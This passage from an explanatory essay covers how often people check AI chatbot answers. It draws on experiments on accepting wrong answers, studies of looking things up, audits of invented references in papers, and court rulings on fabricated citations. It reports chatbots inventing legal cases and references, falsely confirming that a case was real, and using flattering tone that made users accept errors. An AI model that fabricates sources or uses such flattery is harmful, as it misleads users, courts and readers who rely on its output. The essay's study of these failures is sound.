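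A single outcome usually can't show whether a forecast was good. If the chatbot gives the tenant a 70% chance that her landlord will settle and he doesn't, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Only a long record of similar forecasts can test it, by showing whether about 70% of them come true. The tenant has only one case, and she must decide what to do before she knows whether her landlord will settle.

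Advice can be unhelpful even when every fact in it is correct. The Conversation's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) describes a hypothetical person with early-stage cancer who asks a chatbot which alternative clinics can successfully treat it. The chatbot's answer has footnotes but no warning that this might be the wrong question. If every footnote had been accurate, checking them wouldn't have revealed this omission. A doctor might notice it at once, because they would start from the patient's condition.

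Users can still check parts of such answers. If the chatbot advises the tenant to sue, she can look up the rule and the court fee and recalculate the deadline. But she has to decide for herself whether the money is worth months of dispute, because that depends on her priorities.

### When checking by hand is the wrong demand

According to Inference A, a person must check every output by hand. Checking the Riemann proof this way would have been slower and less reliable, since a tired reader can miss a faulty step among 17 million lines. It also makes little sense to have someone click on thousands of links when an 83-line program can find most of the broken ones.

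Software can speed up the search for errors even in a proof that a person wrote. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the general form of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Torres recounts that another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that AI models had helped them find. A specific objection is more useful than a model's overall verdict because a mathematician can examine the step it identifies. Finding no problem is weaker evidence, since the models may all have missed the same error.

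Formal checking is also becoming practical for ordinary research. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. A person who understands both the formal statement and the theorem in the paper still has to make sure that they match.

So it matters more that a check is independent than that it is done by hand. The tenant can use a calculator to check the dates and software to find dead links. But no program can confirm that she described her situation correctly, or that the rule the chatbot chose applies to a lodger. If she has only an hour, she should spend it reading the part of the statute that defines which tenancies it covers.

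## How often people check, and who answers for errors

A good check prevents errors only if someone carries it out. To find out whether people check, researchers have planted wrong answers and counted how many people accept them, recorded which websites people open, watched people at work, and looked for mistakes in finished documents. The results aren't interchangeable, because people can reject a wrong answer without looking anything up, or look it up and still accept it.

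### Accepting a wrong answer

The often-quoted finding that users accept about 80% of faulty AI answers comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which describes three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat alone would cost $1.10.

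In the first experiment, some participants could consult a chatbot next to each problem. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants opened the chat for only about half the problems. When they opened it and the chatbot was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. So they followed a wrong answer from the chatbot in about 42% of all the cases where it was set to be wrong.

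Even that overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have made the same mistake without it. More than half of the answers were wrong when people had no chatbot. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and means that people got nearly a third fewer answers right with the chatbot than without it.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their data show what people answered more clearly than how much they thought. For example, a participant who worked on the bat problem, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered.

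The chatbot also did more good than harm overall. If it is wrong on a share q of the problems, and people behave as they did in the experiment, having it available improves accuracy as long as:

71.0 × (1 − q) + 31.5 × q > 45.8

This holds when q is below about 64%. A chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore still raised average accuracy from about 46% to 51%. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of the research, accepts that deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

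The effect on confidence is harder to defend. Participants with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, but their accuracy was only about 5 percentage points higher. People who had received more wrong answers weren't noticeably less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this suppression occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

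In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which helped. The tenant has a strong incentive to be right about her deposit, but she gets no feedback until her landlord or a court replies.

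A limit of 30 seconds per problem didn't make people follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often, but it made those who rejected them much less likely to find the right answer, which a successful check also requires.

These experiments measure whether people accept an answer, but provide little evidence about whether they look for a source. Participants could solve the problems with pen and paper, and the researchers told online participants not to use outside aids. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw calls the experiments a clean demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild".

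### Who looks things up

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 participants six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each page showed a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for half the questions, and a button that opened a web search. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

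Most people checked either always or never. Of the 199, 82 opened a website other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 never did. Only 54 did so for some questions but not others, as someone deciding case by case would.

Trust in chatbots predicted this behaviour better than anything about the answer did. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an outside website and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. People were somewhat more likely to look elsewhere if they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Whether the answer was right made no detectable difference to how much effort they spent checking it.

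The researchers describe this trust as something participants had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Some participants may have reported less trust because they had just caught the chatbot in several mistakes, so part of the link between trust and checking could come from checking lowering trust.

Half the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth didn't change how often people checked. But it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong, although the estimate is imprecise. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining how they decided what to trust, and four of them saw it as a reason for doubt.

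Opening more ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate either. The researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict, so this isn't very surprising. For the biodiversity question, the answer was Colombia, but a Wikipedia page ranked Venezuela higher. Participants often looked for agreement between sources, and a single page that repeated the chatbot's mistake could satisfy them. People who consulted other AI tools did better, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so they may have been better at this kind of task to begin with.

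The proportion who checked is probably higher than in everyday life. Many people left the study when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them. They also had a search button on every page and earned a small sum for accuracy.

People at work have other reasons for checking or not checking. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers, mostly doctoral students, use chatbots for tasks they had already planned. For half an hour, the participants talked through what they were doing, without knowing the study was about checking.

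Nine people said they didn't trust language models but used them because they were useful. Several put off checking information until they needed it for a paper or thesis. This can be a sensible way to save effort, since much of what people read never gets into their writing. But the authors warn that the moment to check "may never come", and that people keep reasoning from claims they have assumed to be true.

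Six of the 16 noticed a mistake and accepted it. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of an AI model, but decided that it didn't matter for her purpose. She did check where a dataset had come from, because she needed to understand the data. Her choices roughly fit the break-even formula, under which people should check where an error would do the most harm.

Their other habits are harder to justify. People often noticed problems because an answer conflicted with what they already knew, so those new to a topic had fewer warnings and often didn't check at all. One participant who doubted a quotation found it in the original paper, then accepted the next two without checking, even though one correct quotation is very little evidence about the others.

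Some people tried to check the chatbots' answers, but their checks failed. One participant asked a chatbot for sources three times and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Others searched a paper for a phrase from the chatbot's summary and found nothing, because the chatbot had reworded the idea. The chatbots also tended to open by restating the question, which made the rest of the answer look relevant when it wasn't. Some people reread their own prompts for a mistake before they realised the answer was wrong.

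A sample of sixteen people is too small to estimate how often researchers check. The method also misses quick decisions to accept something, because people rarely say aloud that they have decided not to check.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these decisions in mouse movements and keystrokes. They gave 77 people a quiz, an article to summarise and a trip to plan, with a chatbot that supplied plausible false information. Those who let fewer of the errors into their work tended to read the task carefully first and to edit what they had pasted. Those who let more through copied whole sections and kept going back to the chatbot. Some of them hesitated over a false claim and asked the chatbot about it, but then accepted its answer.

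The study can't show how often people would choose to rely on a chatbot, because the researchers told participants to use one and set time limits that made the tasks hard to finish without it. People may also copy because they are rushed or uninterested, in which case preventing copying wouldn't make them more careful.

Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined real conversations with Claude. When Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document or a working app, users were about 3 to 5 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning, check facts or point out missing context. Some may have tested the app or checked the document elsewhere, which the conversations wouldn't show.

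### Whether believing that a model reasons changes checking

If people draw inferences A and B, telling them how a model works should change what they do. The experiment closest to a direct test of this is *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Participants watched a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or they watched no video. The machine video explained how the models generate text.

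In a first study of 470 people, those who watched a video presenting language models as companions credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. In a second study, 604 people also used a model's answers to look up facts. Those who had watched a video presenting models as machines were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers.

The result somewhat supports the idea that a mechanical description makes people more careful. But the machine video didn't change which mental capacities people thought the models had, at least in the first study, so a change in that belief probably doesn't explain the effect. Readers can also notice an inconsistency without consulting a source, and the paper cites earlier work in which people responded much more to an answer's consistency than to its correctness. Readers might accept a consistent answer based on the wrong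 deposit rule just as easily after the video as before it.

Seeing a model's reasoning is different from believing that it reasons. Most of the evidence on seeing it suggests that people become more likely to accept the model's answers, as in the experiment with people playing hiring managers. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study in which adding explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct.

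People can examine a model's reasoning when it is visible, and *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do so. Each of the 800 participants saw one example, made up of a picture, a moral scenario and a model's verdict with its reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| What the researchers had done to the reasoning | People who reported an error |
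|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5% |
| Left out an important step or premise | 39.4% |
| Added a contradiction | 69.0% |
| Added an invented detail | 66.3% |

People missed most of the omissions, even though the question had prompted them to look for errors. Since 15.5% reported an error when there was none, some of the correct reports were probably guesses. People were less likely to report an error when the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", but their agreement with the verdict and trust in the model were no higher.

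The study had no group that saw a verdict without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning helps or hurts overall. It also used moral questions, which have no statute to consult. But the tenant does have to worry about omissions. If a reply applies the deposit rule to her dates but leaves out the exception for lodgers, she could agree with every step, because the reply contains no contradiction or invented detail.

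### Getting people to think first

Designers can make people slow down before they accept an answer. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment with 200 people by Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard, who tried measures such as a checklist or a timer that delayed the response. These worked better than explanations when a simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, but participants disliked them. People who tended to enjoy thinking problems through benefited most.

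Practicing with a chatbot may not make people better at checking either. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study in which 67 people spent four weeks judging whether news headlines and their pictures were genuine. They were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them. When they judged new items alone in the fourth week, their accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than before the study began, and about a quarter of them thought they were improving.

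The researchers compare this to the way satellite navigation weakens people's sense of direction. The study used only about 50 news items, so a few unusually hard ones could have affected the result. It measured how well people judged stories on their own, not how often they looked for a second source. Someone who has become worse at spotting fakes by eye could still be good at checking where a picture came from.

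People later did better without help when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions than when it had given them direct answers, although the questions could slow them down at first. Someone with a deadline, such as a tenant who wants to know by Friday whether to write to her landlord, will probably prefer the direct answer.

### Invented references in published papers

Scientists have more reason than most people to check their references, and others can find out whether they did. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical research, and from three collections of preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. The researchers searched for each reference's title in two large databases, then searched Google Scholar for the titles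 they hadn't found.

Some references had always failed such a search because of misprints or gaps in the databases. The share of failures was stable until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treated the rise above the earlier level as the number of invented references. This avoids accusing any particular author, but it also means they can't say which unmatched references are invented.

By August 2025 the estimated share of invented references was:

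| Collection | Invented references |
|---|---|
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central (published papers) | 0.27% |
| arXiv (mainly physics, maths and computing preprints) | 0.39% |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% |

They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued to the end of the year. An arXiv preprint has about 30 references on average, so a rate of 0.39% means roughly one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. Most of the affected papers contained only a few, so a reader who checked a handful of references from one of them would probably find nothing wrong.

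The rates are far lower than in Naser's audit of references that models supplied on request. Most references in papers presumably don't come from a chatbot, and authors may have caught many of the invented ones that did. The audit of papers shows that a great many authors put their names on a paper with at least one reference they can't have read. It can't show what share of AI-suggested references authors check, because it counts only the errors that remained in the papers.

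Moderators and editors caught few of the invented references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected contained them at several times the usual rate, but the researchers estimate that 78.8% of all invented references still got past moderation. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. That figure could be somewhat too high, since some unmatched references may be real works that the databases lack, and an editor would have no reason to remove those. Still, a reviewer who had searched for every title would have questioned most of the unmatched references.

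People with less experience were more likely to cite invented work. Senior authors on affected papers had published less before 2023 than authors on comparable papers, and small teams had higher rates of invented citations than large ones. A larger team has more people who might recognise that a paper doesn't exist. The study of academic researchers suggests that beginners may also find it harder to tell whether a paper is real.

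The mistakes also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and a growing number of these entries are for publications that don't exist, so someone who searches for an invented title may find it listed. A few years ago, that search would have been a check independent of the chatbot, but now the same kind of invention can affect both the chatbot's answer and the search results.

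The audit covers only citations to titles that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues think authors more often cite real papers for claims those papers don't support, and that these errors are harder to detect.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, but the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. This is some evidence that work can speed up without a higher rate of serious mistakes, perhaps because programmers run tests and faulty software tends to fail visibly. But developers reverse only the changes whose faults they notice and can't easily repair, so the figures would miss a security hole that nobody has found. And if the share reversed stays the same, doubling the number of changes also doubles the number of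 reversals.

### What courts require

A person who files an invented citation in court has to answer for it. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The judge did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools, but he held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

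Material invented by AI kept appearing in court filings after the fine. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions that deal with such material, and it had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025. Many involve people who were representing themselves. Large firms make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues cite a New York Times report from April 2026 in which Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American firm, said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because it isn't known how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, or how many inventions judges and opponents have missed.

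In *Ayinde*, a June 2025 judgment covering two cases, England's High Court set out lawyers' duty to check their research. In one case, the barrister for a homeless man challenging a London council had cited five decisions that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research his client did with AI tools, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that lawyers who file false citations risk contempt proceedings.

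The judges said that freely available chatbots can't do reliable legal research. They held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments, before using them in their work. They compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for the work of a trainee or for information from an internet search.

That comparison shows that the duty doesn't depend on reasoning. The lawyer is responsible for what comes from a trainee, who reasons, and from a search engine, which doesn't reason in any demanding sense. Even if someone proved that chatbots reason exactly as trainees do, the lawyer would still have to look up the cases. The court's remark about chatbots concerned their reliability, so better tools could make it out of date without changing the lawyer's responsibility.

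The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, is more flexible, saying that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who wants an AI tool to summarise many contracts can first test it on a smaller number by comparing its summaries with the documents. If the summaries are accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read all the other contracts herself. But as with the company's sorted emails, a small sample may miss the one contract with an unusual clause.

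Neither approach follows inference A or inference B. The English duty applies to a source that reasons, so under that duty reasoning doesn't make checking unnecessary. The American opinion allows lawyers to rely on some outputs they haven't checked, if they have good evidence about the tool.

### Who pays when the chatbot is wrong

Courts have also had to decide when a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the man about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

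The airline also argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. He had no duty to check because the company had offered him the information as its own.

The company that makes a general-purpose chatbot is in a different position. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had generated a false claim for a journalist that a radio host faced accusations of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, found it was false and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned that the chatbot could be wrong, and partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The ruling might have been different if he had believed and repeated it. Both decisions come from lower courts or tribunals, so they don't settle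 the law elsewhere.

Providers' terms make checking the user's job. OpenAI told users, in the terms of use in force in 2025, not to treat an output as their only source of truth and to evaluate its accuracy before using or sharing it. Anthropic told people in its consumer terms not to rely on outputs without independently confirming their accuracy. Read literally, these terms match the conclusion of inference A.

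The companies don't base their conclusion on A's first premise. OpenAI describes its reasoning models as thinking, but its terms make no exception for them. The terms mainly affect who bears the loss if an answer is wrong. A company has good reason to want this protection however its product works, and would still want it if only one answer in a thousand were wrong.

### Whether anyone can check everything

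Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that almost 90% of the utterances in conversations where people look for information contain a claim worth checking. If somebody receives 20 answers a day with five such claims in each, checking them all at two minutes per claim would take more than three hours. Hardly anyone will do this for minor questions, such as which day the council collects recycling, and by the break-even formula those answers aren't worth the time to check.

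As models improve, people find it harder to keep checking every answer. If 3% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, someone who checks them all will find the first mistake, on average, at about the 33rd answer. Each correct answer before that gives them a reason to skip the next check. One of the academic researchers left two quotations unchecked after a single check found no error.

A duty to check is more realistic when it covers a limited set of claims that people can verify quickly. In the second English case, the solicitor's client was claiming tens of millions of pounds. At five minutes each, the solicitor could have searched for all 45 authorities in under four hours, and he would probably have found the first missing one within minutes. Reading every decision to see whether it supported the argument would have taken longer, but lawyers had to do that before chatbots existed.

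Penalties may help, though probably not enough by themselves. In the University of Pennsylvania experiments, payment and immediate feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. A court sanction is a much larger incentive, but it usually comes long after the mistake and only to those who are caught. A lawyer who has filed several unchecked citations without trouble has wrongly learned that checking is unnecessary.

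Someone other than the user can often check answers with less effort. A journal could check every reference list against a database before peer review, and a court could do the same with citations in legal filings. These checks would happen no matter how much the writer trusts chatbots. The writer would still have to read the sources to see whether they support the claims.

The tenant has no professional duty to check the chatbot's answer and no editor to check it for her. If she sends her landlord a letter that relies on an invented decision, he may ignore it. If she files it with a court, she will have to explain it to the judge, and the chatbot's provider will already have told her in its terms to check.
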